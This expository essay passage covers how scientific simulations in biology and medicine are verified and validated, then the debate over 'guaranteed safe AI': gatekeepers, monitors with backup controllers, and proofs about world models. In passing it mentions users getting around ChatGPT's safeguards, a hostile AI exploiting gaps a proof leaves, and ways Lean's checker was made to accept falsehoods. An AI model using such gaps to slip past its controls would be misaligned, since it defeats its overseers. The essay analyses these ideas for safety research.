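Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that problems like this one are unavoidable. They wrote about simulations of groundwater and rock chemistry, some of which governments wanted to use to judge the safety of nuclear waste sites. They expected the argument to apply to many biological models too.

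In a closed system, such as a mathematical proof or an algorithm, people fix what every symbol means, so they can prove statements about it. A scientific model may contain closed parts, but it becomes an open system when applied to nature, because it needs inputs that nobody knows completely. For example, a groundwater simulation requires values for how easily water flows through the rock at every point, and measuring them all would mean digging up the region.

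Agreement with observations doesn't show that a simulation's scientific model is true. Oreskes and her colleagues give the example of a person who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home." Finding that person at home doesn't show that it is raining. Similarly, a true scientific model would match the data, but a different one might match equally well, as in the epidemic example, or two errors might cancel out.

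They also criticise a common test in which researchers fit a scientific model to half the data and then compare it with the other half. The model usually fits the second half poorly, so the researchers adjust its parameters again, which means the second half can no longer test the model independently. Even a model that fits all past data may stop fitting when conditions change. A review of five studies that compared earlier groundwater predictions with what later happened found that none of the predictions had been accurate.

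Not everyone accepts the conclusion. Rykiel (1996) describes ecologists' views of validation as often mutually exclusive. Some consider it essential, some consider it impossible, and others think researchers can only show that a scientific model is invalid. The dispute is partly about words. Oreskes and her colleagues object to "validation" as a claim that a scientific model represents reality, and prefer "confirmation", which comes in degrees. They recommend comparing output with observations and reporting how well the two agree.

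The logical argument is correct, but it applies to every scientific hypothesis, as they acknowledge. Engineers still build bridges with Newton's laws, which are not exactly true, because people have tested those laws in a huge range of conditions that includes bridges. A user therefore needs to know whether a scientific model is accurate enough for a particular purpose and whether anyone has tested it under similar conditions. Both epidemic programs are accurate enough to forecast next week's infections, but their predictions about vaccination are untested because the early data include no period when many people were immune. Weather forecasters can compare their forecasts with the next day's weather thousands of times, but nobody can test predictions that way for a waste site that has to stay safe for thousands of years.

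In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) argued that people can check the code and the numerical solution with high confidence, and that validation is the main bottleneck. AI agents that write proofs further reduce the effort of checking, which was already the easier part.

### Loose parameters and tight predictions

Simulations of cells have many more parameters than the epidemic program. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) examined 17 published models of processes such as daily rhythms, metabolism and cell division, each with about ten to more than 200 parameters. It calculated how much the simulated amount of each molecule changes when the parameters differ from their published values.

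In all 17 models, some combinations of parameters affected behaviour strongly while others had almost no effect. Such models are called *sloppy*. In all but one, the parameters could move more than 1,000 times as far in the least sensitive direction as in the most sensitive one for the same change in behaviour. The epidemic program has a milder version of this. Early in the outbreak, raising both rates by 0.1 leaves the growth rate unchanged, whereas raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 changes it by 0.2.

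More data of the same kind may not help much. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that even with 100 measurements for every parameter, each accurate to 10%, many parameters in most of the 17 models would still be uncertain by more than 100%. This is an optimistic test, because the imaginary data came from the models themselves and so contained nothing the equations couldn't explain.

A model can make precise predictions even when its parameters are poorly known. An earlier team had fitted a scientific model of how rat cells respond to growth signals, estimating 48 parameters from 68 data points across 14 experiments. The plausible range of every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. Yet the fitted model predicted the cells' responses to some interventions precisely enough to be useful, and experiments confirmed several of these predictions. The fit had narrowly constrained the combinations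 of parameters that those predictions depended on.

Measuring each parameter separately can give less accurate predictions than fitting them together. Suppose researchers measure the epidemic's infection rate as 0.5 a day and its recovery rate as 0.2 a day, each to within 10%. The growth rate could be anything from 0.23 to 0.37 a day, so after two weeks the largest forecast is seven times the smallest. Fitting both rates to a few accurate case counts would give a much more precise growth rate, although it wouldn't determine either rate individually.

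Gutenkunst and colleagues conclude that researchers should focus on predictions instead of parameters. That is good advice as long as the new situation depends on the same combinations of parameters as the old data. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, warn that an experiment chosen to determine the loose parameters may involve a mechanism that the equations leave out, and the scientific model then stops fitting the data. For a vaccination campaign, the delay before people become infectious could be such a mechanism.

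### How many published simulations anyone can repeat

Testing a scientific model requires knowing exactly what the model is. In *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling*, Tiwari, Kananathan and colleagues (2021) tried to rebuild 455 published models, all systems of differential equations, from 152 journals, spending about a week on each. They wrote the equations in a standard format, ran them in different software from the original, and counted a model as reproduced if at least one of the article's main simulation graphs came out the same.

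| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worked from the published description | 233 | 51% |
| Worked after the team corrected errors | 40 | 9% |
| Worked with the authors' help | 13 | 3% |
| Never worked | 169 | 37% |

The most common known reasons for failure were missing parameter values, missing starting amounts and inconsistent equations. In 70 cases the team couldn't tell what was wrong. For 90 models, it tried to contact the authors, and 27 replied.

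The team didn't choose models at random. It chose them partly because of funding and its own interests, and was less likely to choose one that initially looked broken. It therefore thinks the true failure rate is probably higher. *Making PBPK models more reproducible in practice* (2024), a paper on simulations of how drugs spread through the body, repeats a claim that over 95% of more than 1,200 models failed such tests. That figure comes from a personal communication, so it is much weaker evidence than the study of 455 models.

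Formal verification could prevent some of these failures. Tiwari and colleagues often corrected wrong signs in equations. If an article's epidemic equations added βSI to the susceptible group instead of subtracting it, the proof that the total population stays constant would fail. A program with a missing starting value wouldn't run. But the team also found misplaced decimal points, such as 0.01 for 0.001, which the proof would miss because the total population stays constant with either value. A simulation that anyone can repeat may still describe the cell incorrectly.

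### A whole cell in a computer

The most detailed simulation of a living thing so far is of a bacterium called JCVI-syn3A. Researchers had removed most of the genes it could live without, leaving fewer than 500. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-dimensional simulation of its whole life cycle, including metabolism, DNA replication, growth and division. *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026) reports that simulating one 105-minute cycle takes six days, and that the average length of a simulated cycle is within two minutes of the real length.

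The simulation also reproduces the number of ribosomes (the cell's protein factories), the lifetime of its RNA messages, and the ratio between the amounts of the DNA stretches that the cell copies first and last. A program that gets all of these roughly right is much harder to dismiss than one that fits a single curve.

A simulation's match with data that shaped it is weaker evidence than a match with new data. The team used microscope images to constrain how the cell grows, and Yates reports that experiments on DNA copying and on the symmetry of division both guided and validated the work. In an extreme case, the way a model is built guarantees the match. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A's expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* (2026) points out that two earlier structural models of such cells placed the ribosomes first and then fitted the DNA into the remaining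 space. This procedure forced the DNA to spread through the whole cell, as it does in reality.

The simulation's predictions of how much daughter cells differ would be a better test if someone measured those differences afterwards. The cell also has parts that nobody understands. JCVI, the institute that created the bacterium, counted 92 genes of unknown function among 493. Researchers can prove that a program carries out its listed reactions correctly, but that list will leave out any reaction they don't know about.

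### Virtual cells that learn from data

Other teams train machine-learning systems, often called virtual cells, instead of writing equations for the cell's chemistry. The training data are measurements of how gene activity changes when researchers weaken a gene or add a drug. There is little to prove about such a system beyond simple facts about its output, so almost all the evidence for it has to come from validation.

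The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs a yearly contest called the Virtual Cell Challenge. In 2025 the task was to predict how human stem cells respond when particular genes are weakened. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the entries didn't consistently beat simple baselines, and that almost all were worse than the baseline at predicting the actual gene activity levels. Teams also found that exaggerating every predicted change raised one of the scores.

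The 2026 contest was harder. Teams had to predict responses in cell types for which they had seen only the undisturbed state (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). According to *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech, the leading teams took results from real experiments on other cell types, where researchers had already weakened most of the same genes, and adjusted them to fit the new cells.

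The leading entries didn't adjust their predictions enough for different types of cell. When researchers weaken the same gene in different types of cell, the measured responses have a similarity of 0.55 on Arc's scale. Among ten leading entries, the predicted responses had similarities between 0.77 and 0.89. The entries also predicted too many effects. Weakening a gene typically changed the activity of 22 to 44 other genes, but in the preliminary round the winning team's system typically predicted changes in about 500. Accuracy fell on a brain-cancer cell line in which the real effects were unusually widespread.

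*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model from Google DeepMind that takes gene activity as input instead of text. CellGemma learns how each type of cell departs from the average response. In 32 tests on data it hadn't seen, it recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for simply predicting the average. The team then used it to search 15,000 compounds for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to attack. Some of the suggested compounds worked in laboratory tests, although the effect varied between cell lines.

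CellGemma's guesses, like a language model's guesses about invariants, are useful here because a later check rejects the bad ones. In biology, that check is an experiment, which costs more than running a proof checker and covers only the cells in the dish.

### Results that hold for every parameter value

Proof can contribute more to biology when a conclusion doesn't depend on the parameters. The *deficiency-zero theorem*, which Fritz Horn, Roy Jackson and Martin Feinberg developed in the 1970s, gives such conclusions about networks of chemical reactions. It assumes that each reaction's speed is proportional to the product of the amounts of the substances it uses.

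Consider a hormone H that binds to a receptor R to form a pair C, which can separate again. To apply the theorem, one counts three things:

- the different combinations that appear on either side of a reaction, here H + R and C, so 2;
- the separate pieces of the network, here 1;
- the independent ways in which reactions can change the amounts, here 1, because separation just undoes binding.

The *deficiency* is the first number minus the other two, here 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. If the deficiency is zero and each reaction can be undone by some path of reactions, the system has exactly one steady state in which all the substances are present, for any positive rates and any given total amounts. The system returns to that state after a small disturbance.

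In this example, with 60 hormone molecules and 100 receptors, binding and separation balance when (60 − C)(100 − C) = kC, where C is the number of bound pairs and k depends on the two rates. As C rises from 0 to 60, the left side falls to zero while the right side rises from zero, so the two sides are equal at exactly one value of C, whatever k is. The theorem extends this conclusion to networks far too large to solve by hand.

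It doesn't give the position of the steady state. If k is 30, the cell ends up with 40 pairs, and if k is 160, it ends up with 20. Gutenkunst and colleagues likewise describe predictions that don't depend on parameters as mostly qualitative.

Qualitative results can still rule out a scientific model. In the epidemic equations, an infection turns S + I into 2I and a recovery turns I into R. These reactions have four combinations, two pieces and two independent changes, so the deficiency is again zero. But recovered people never become susceptible again, so no path leads back. In that case, the theorem rules out any steady state or repeating cycle in which all three groups are present. If a real disease comes back every winter, no choice of β and γ can make these equations reproduce that pattern, because they are missing something, perhaps births or fading immunity.

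### Gene networks as switches

Biologists often don't know the rates at all, but know which genes switch which others on or off. A *Boolean network* treats each gene as either on or off. Suppose genes A and B each switch the other off, and each comes on when the other is off. If one gene changes at a time, the network settles into one of two stable states, A on with B off or B on with A off. Such a pair could let a cell commit to one of two fates.

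Two genes have four states. A network of n genes has 2<sup>n</sup>, and checking them all amounts to a proof about the network. At a billion states a second, 40 genes take about 18 minutes, 60 take about 36 years, and the 493 genes of JCVI-syn3A would take far too long. Solvers can often handle larger networks by reasoning about many states at once, as in the lock server proof, which uses an inductive invariant, but no known method is fast for every large network.

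The result also depends on an assumption about timing. If both genes change at the same moment, the network can alternate forever between both on and both off. Real genes are unlikely to switch at exactly the same moment every time, so this cycle probably results from the assumption. An exhaustive search would still correctly identify the cycle as a behaviour of that Boolean network.

### Covering a range of parameters

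When researchers know the rates only roughly, a proof can cover the whole range of plausible values. If the epidemic's infection rate is between 0.4 and 0.5 and its recovery rate is between 0.1 and 0.2, the reproduction number is at most 0.5/0.1 = 5. Infections then fall for every combination of these rates when more than 80% of the population is immune.

Data can tighten this bound. If early growth shows that the two rates differ by 0.3, the highest possible reproduction number is 4, and a target above 75% is enough. A government that doesn't know which of the two programs is right can then choose a target that works for both. This is often more useful than a precise forecast from one set of values. The guarantee fails if the true rates lie outside the range or the equations omit an important delay.

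### An artificial pancreas

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower their blood glucose, but too much can lower it so far that they lose consciousness or die. An *artificial pancreas* consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a controller that sets the dose. A much simplified safety rule shows what a proof about the controller has to assume.

The safety property is that glucose never falls below 70 milligrams per decilitre. Let G be the patient's glucose and A the number of units of insulin that the pump has delivered but that haven't acted yet. The proof assumes that:

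- each unit of insulin lowers glucose by at most 50;
- nothing except insulin lowers glucose;
- the sensor is wrong by at most 10;
- the pump delivers exactly what the controller requests, and the patient takes no other insulin;
- the controller never underestimates A.

Before delivering a dose, the controller subtracts 10 from the sensor reading, then another 50 for every unit in A and in the new dose. It delivers the dose only if the result is at least 70. If the reading is 180 and one unit is still active, it can deliver at most one more.

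The inductive invariant is G − 50A ≥ 70. The controller's check preserves it whenever the pump delivers a dose. As insulin acts, each unit lowers G by at most 50 and 50A by exactly 50, so G − 50A doesn't decrease. Meals only raise G. So if the invariant holds when the pump starts, glucose never falls below 70. An AI agent could probably prove this in minutes and verify the pump's code against it.

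The theorem guarantees safety only if its assumptions about the patient hold. Exercise can make insulin more effective and also lowers glucose directly. If each unit lowers glucose by 75 during a run, two units take a patient from 180 to 30, which is life-threatening, even though the controller has followed its rule exactly. A sensor can also give a wrong reading when the patient sleeps on it. More cautious assumptions, such as that each unit could lower glucose by 100, protect more patients but leave many of them with too little insulin. The specification also needs an upper limit on glucose, to rule out a pump that never delivers insulin, and proving that glucose stays below that limit requires assumptions about meals.

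Doctors have to measure how much a unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar. This number can't be found by proof, and it changes with illness, stress and the time of day. A monitor can compare the predicted fall with the actual one and raise an alarm when they disagree, but it can't stop insulin that is already in the body from working.

### What regulators ask for instead of proof

Developers test controllers that automate insulin dosing on simulated patients before testing them on people. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua as a substitute for animal trials, though trials on people were still necessary. The simulator contains many virtual patients whose bodies respond differently to insulin.

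Standards for medical simulation require more evidence for a scientific model when relying on it is riskier, but they don't require anyone to show that the model is true. The main standard for medical devices is V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018, and the FDA's 2023 guidance takes a similar approach. Developers first state the question they want to answer and the exact role of the simulation in answering it. They then assess the risk, which depends on how heavily the decision relies on the simulation and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A glucose simulator needs modest evidence if it helps engineers choose which of two designs to test first, but much more if its results replace a trial.

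Evidence that a simulation predicts a living system has to cover the code, the numerical error, and the agreement with measurements. Formal verification could provide very strong evidence about the code, and error bounds could do the same for the numerical error. For the agreement with measurements, developers have to justify their choice of experiments and report the uncertainty in both the measurements and the simulation.

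Advice for health care in general is similar. *Addressing barriers in comprehensiveness, accessibility, reusability, interoperability and reproducibility of computational models* lists some of the ten published rules for credible modelling, which include defining the context, using relevant data, evaluating the model in that context and stating its limitations. Tiwari and colleagues' scorecard adds practical questions, such as whether the authors list every parameter and share their code.

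Under V&V 40, developers should also explain why their comparisons apply to the intended use. A simulator that agrees well with measurements from resting adults may make poor predictions about a six-year-old playing football, so its developers would need data from active children or a good reason to think the difference doesn't matter.

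## The case for AI-drafted world models, and its critics

The proof about the insulin pump needed only a few facts about the patient, such as how far a unit of insulin can lower glucose. Some researchers want to make powerful AI systems safe in a similar way, by describing a system's surroundings mathematically and letting it act only if a proof shows that the consequences will be acceptable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) calls this approach "guaranteed safe AI". Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers.

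Proponents argue that testing is not enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safety measures within a day. Proponents compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

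The proposal has three parts. The *world model* is a formal model of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For example, suppose an AI system controls the gates of a reservoir and tries to generate as much electricity as possible. The specification is that the water never rises above 10 metres. The world model has two assumptions:

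- Rivers and rain raise the water at a rate of 0 to 20 centimetres an hour.
- Fully open gates lower it at 30 centimetres an hour.

A small program called a *gatekeeper* checks the water level every hour. If the level is 9.8 metres or less, the AI system may set the gates to any position for the next hour, because the water can rise by at most 20 centimetres in that time. If the level is higher, the gatekeeper opens the gates fully and the water falls. So "the water is at or below 10 metres" is an inductive invariant. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI system makes decisions, so it holds even if the system is a neural network that nobody understands.

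An engineer could write this world model in a few minutes, but nobody could write one for a national power grid so easily. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest that language models write world models as *probabilistic programs*, which are programs that make some random choices. For the reservoir, such a program might draw each hour's rainfall at random, with probabilities based on past records. Combining several of the paper's suggestions gives a procedure like this:

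1. AI agents read manuals, research and measurements, and draft several world models.
2. They compare the drafts with data and give less weight to those that predict badly.
3. Experts review the remaining drafts and the specification.
4. An AI agent searches for a proof that a controller or plan meets the specification in all the world models that are still plausible, and a proof checker checks it.
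5. While the controller runs, a monitor compares observations with the world models. If they disagree, a simpler backup controller takes over.

### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling AI that is smarter than people. They write that however intelligent an AI system is, "it can't do what is provably impossible". They want AI to write programs that come with proofs, as in Necula and Lee's scheme for operating systems, and they want computer chips that run only such programs. AI could write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker.

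In one of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples, terrorists use AI to design and release a deadly virus. Under their proposal, the design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would all work only with a proof of safety.

They base the claim that nothing else will do on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every situation the axioms allow can be proved from them. So if a safety property has no proof, the axioms allow some situation that violates it, and a powerful hostile AI system may well find that situation.

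This argument works for a completely described computer program, because every situation the description allows can really happen, but it works less well for a reservoir. If the gates could lower the water by only 15 centimetres an hour, nobody could prove that the water stays below 10 metres, because the world model allows an inflow of 20 centimetres an hour forever, even though a real river might never do that. A missing proof can therefore mean either that the reservoir is unsafe or that the world model is too loose.

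Tegmark and Omohundro also rely on the proof checker never accepting a falsehood. In 2026, people working with AI found several ways to make Lean's checker accept one.

### Dickson's critique

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson responds to both papers. He begins by noting that no drone or DNA synthesis machine comes with a proof that it can't cause harm. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money even without any threat from AI, so he argues that some would already exist if they were practical.

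The software of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, is one of the closest existing examples. Engineers used formal verification to show that the code would not fail because of bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

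Dickson's main examples come from biology. He argues that precisely predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating the virus and an entire human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell. Researchers have since simulated such a cell's whole life cycle, but a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Simulating a body would also require data about its starting state. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, and people had to correct its errors by hand.

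Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying the proposal calls for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Some harms are also hard to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so a proof that a chatbot never misinforms anyone would need a definition of misinformation that covers such cases, and a world model of everyone who might see the chatbot's answers.

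Dickson asks how the buyer of a DNA synthesis machine, even given a proof about it, would know that the proof describes the machine on the bench, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. The user of an internet chatbot can't inspect the machine it runs on at all. He concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspections.

A commenter on Dickson's post objected that he was attacking a much harder task than the one proposed. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and a machine that compares each order with a list of forbidden sequences doesn't need to simulate the body. But they also suggest an AI system that checks whether the risk from any sequence stays below some limit, and Tegmark and Omohundro want design software that produces only molecules that are provably safe for humans. Dickson's objection applies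 to both of these proposals. A list of forbidden sequences also can't stop a virus that nobody has seen before. A list of permitted sequences could, but it would block new vaccines until someone approved them.

### Three meanings of "guarantee"

Part of the dispute is about what a guarantee is. For the reservoir, the word could mean any of these:

| Meaning | Statement about the reservoir |
|---|---|
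| Certainty | The water will never rise above 10 metres |
| A limit on a probability | The chance that it rises above 10 metres this year is at most 1% |
| A limit that depends on the world model | If the inflow and the gates behave as described, it never rises above 10 metres |

Dickson says that defenders of the approach mostly expect failure rates of 0% in the physical world. He would find rough estimates much more reasonable, though less useful. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied that this is a false choice. Her *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that one can also prove a limit on a probability, for example that a part has at most a 1% chance of overheating. She agrees that all such guarantees are about a world model.

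Dickson's criticism fits Tegmark and Omohundro, who write as if proof could deliver certainty about the world. It is less fair to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition explicitly includes limits on probabilities. But a guarantee about the world model applies to the reservoir only if somebody can put a limit on the probability that the model is wrong, and the two sides disagree about whether anyone can.

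### The five premises

The proposal needs five things to be true, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

**AI can draft world models of complex domains.** Dalrymple and colleagues cite early work in which language models wrote probabilistic programs, and acknowledge that making these programs predict accurately is a major challenge. They also argue that an AI system must be able to predict the world to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if AI becomes dangerous, good world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a system could do great damage by exploiting one weakness it understands well, and its knowledge might remain in a neural network that nobody can turn into a readable program.

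The evidence is now better for software, with examples such as Specula's formal models of real systems. But an agent can rerun a program at any time to test a guess, which it can't do with an epidemic. In biology, the entries in the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge didn't consistently beat simple baselines.

**People can review what AI drafts.** A world model written as a program with named quantities is easier to review than a neural network, and reviewers can run it on cases they understand. The objection is that a world model may be too large to review thoroughly. Buzzard knew of nobody who had carefully checked all the definitions behind one AI-written proof in mathematics, and a world model of a power grid could need far more definitions.

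Reviewers can also miss omissions. The reservoir's specification does not cover the town downstream, so the gatekeeper could flood the town by opening the gates and still satisfy the theorem.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any description of human behaviour can be both accurate and readable. They propose letting the world model include a set of possible behaviours and proving that the AI system is safe for all of them. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would do this for human psychology. If the set includes every possible reaction to a chatbot's answer, some of those reactions will be dangerous, so no answer can be proved safe. With a smaller set, somebody has to justify leaving reactions out.

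Ammann's strongest point is that a world model can be correct without being precise, as long as its stated uncertainty covers what really happens. "The temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. For the same reason, a proof doesn't need complete data about the starting state, although Dickson assumes it does. The proof about the reservoir, for example, doesn't need a weather forecast.

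She gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was hard to simulate, but the team found that three imaginary springs were a good enough substitute. As she says, the team had no proven limit on the springs' error, so the example shows that a simple description can be useful, but not that anyone can guarantee its accuracy.

Wider ranges are safer but more restrictive. If a storm can bring 50 centimetres an hour, the water rises by 20 centimetres an hour even with the gates fully open. If storms last up to ten hours, the reservoir needs at least 2 metres of spare room, so it stores less water for generating electricity. If storms can last indefinitely, no gatekeeper can keep the water below 10 metres.

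Dalrymple and colleagues also explain how to allow for a world model that is sometimes wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε in each step, a plan that is safe in the world model is safe in reality for *n* steps with probability of at least

*(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>*

With hourly steps and an ε of 0.1%, this is 97.6% for a day but only about 0.02% for a year. The reservoir may be much safer than that, because most errors won't cause a flood, but the formula can't show it. Guaranteeing 99% for a year requires an ε of about one in a million. The operators would need about three million independent hours without an error, or 340 years, to establish that with 95% confidence from observations alone. They could combine records from many reservoirs, but one storm can affect several of them, and the climate is changing. Knowing the physics of rainfall could reduce the data they need, but the guarantee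 would then depend on that knowledge too.

**Checking scales to large systems.** This premise has gained the most support since 2024. Even Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, and Claude has since written them for many open-source libraries. Those proofs are about ordinary programs, and Ammann thinks a conventional proof may be out of reach for a neural network that controls a power grid. *Safeguarded AI*, her 2026 plan for a British research programme, suggests training a second neural network to serve as a *certificate*. A certificate assigns a number to each state of the system, much as physicists assign an amount of energy to a swinging pendulum. If the number always falls until the system reaches a safe resting state, the system is stable. Finding a suitable certificate is hard. Checking one is easier, but the check still has to cover every state of the grid, and the grid's description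 still has to be right.

**A monitor can trigger a safe fallback in time.** The monitor checks the world model, on which the guarantee depends. Ammann describes a design in which an advanced controller may take any action that a simple backup controller can still correct. The proof then has to cover only the next few steps, which makes it much easier.

The monitor helps only if the system is still far enough from danger when the monitor intervenes, and how far is enough depends on how wrong the world model is. Suppose the storm adds 50 centimetres of water an hour to the reservoir, which the original world model rules out. If the water is at 7 metres when the monitor detects this and opens the gates, the operators have 15 hours to find another solution. If it is at 9.8 metres, they have one hour.

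Some actions have no fallback. A car can pull over, but no backup controller can recall a virus after its release, so the world model has to be right before the system takes such an action.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing these ideas since mid-2024 in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which is due to finish at the end of 2027. David "davidad" Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, initially led the programme, and Ammann is now its director. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of persuading governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through gatekeepers.

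Part of the money paid for theory. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists many projects, including work on randomised distributed systems at University College London and on certificates at the University of Birmingham. By September 2026, some had closed and others were still active. Together they are supposed to produce a common mathematical language for world models, specifications and proofs.

A second part was meant to fund a team that would train specialised AI to use this language. Dalrymple stopped the competition for this funding shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general-purpose AI was improving faster than he had expected, so he thought many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon exist anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's tools.

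In the May 2026 plan, Ammann also judged that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and chose cybersecurity as the first area of application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announces £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware. One aim is to protect code that runs on millions of Android devices.

The programme's first applications are therefore in an area where the critics already expected formal verification to work. Dickson recommends it for the software that runs power plants and water treatment facilities, and Hatfield-Dodds is "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Ammann lists power grids, medical devices and epidemics as later applications. For scientific models, she writes that the goal may have to shift from correctness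 to consistency. A proof could show, for example, that the parts of an epidemic model do not contradict each other.

Her plan also treats two of Dickson's concerns as open problems. People who receive a proof need a reason to believe that it applies to the actual system, and nobody knows how quickly the methods will spread from cybersecurity to other fields.

In May 2026, the programme was still aiming to produce demonstrations on important real systems. The best example in Ammann's plan comes from an older programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which verified software including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real vehicles, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. This is good evidence that proofs can keep attackers out of a physical machine's software, but the proofs didn't cover how the helicopter flies or the weather.

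### Results that would settle the dispute

Both sides want more verified software and accept that a proof about a world model may not hold in the real world. They disagree about what AI can add, and experiments could help settle most of these disputes.

| Question | Result that should persuade critics | Result that should persuade defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI draft a world model that stays right? | AI agents publish ranges for a real power grid or river system, and a year of new data stays within them as often as stated | The data leave the ranges much more often than stated, especially in unusual conditions |
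| Are ranges that are wide enough to be right still useful? | A verified controller performs about as well as the existing one | The backup controller runs most of the time, or operators switch the gatekeeper off |
| Can a world model include people? | A proof rules out some specific kind of manipulation, and independent testers can't produce it | Every proposed set of human reactions either blocks nearly all answers or omits reactions that testers observe |
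| Can a buyer tell that a proof fits a machine? | Inspectors reliably find hidden changes in test machines | Changed machines regularly pass inspection |

The second question matters most to Hatfield-Dodds, who thinks the approach can't compete with generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the cost should fall over time because many AI systems can share the same world model and specification. That is plausible for a reservoir, where the water behaves the same way whatever software controls the gates. It is less plausible for a market or a social network, where people change their behaviour in response to the AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a version of this problem when they note that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

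The two sides also disagree about timing. Dickson predicts that AI will help greatly with world models only once it is far more capable than people, which would be too late to make that AI safe. Ammann thinks AI could do this soon with enough effort. The rapid progress in writing proofs doesn't settle the disagreement, because an AI agent can use a proof checker to find out within minutes whether a proof is right, while testing a world model of a disease may require waiting for the next outbreak. A better test would be for AI agents to draft a world model of some biological process that experts don't yet understand, state how uncertain they are, and then correctly predict the results of new experiments.
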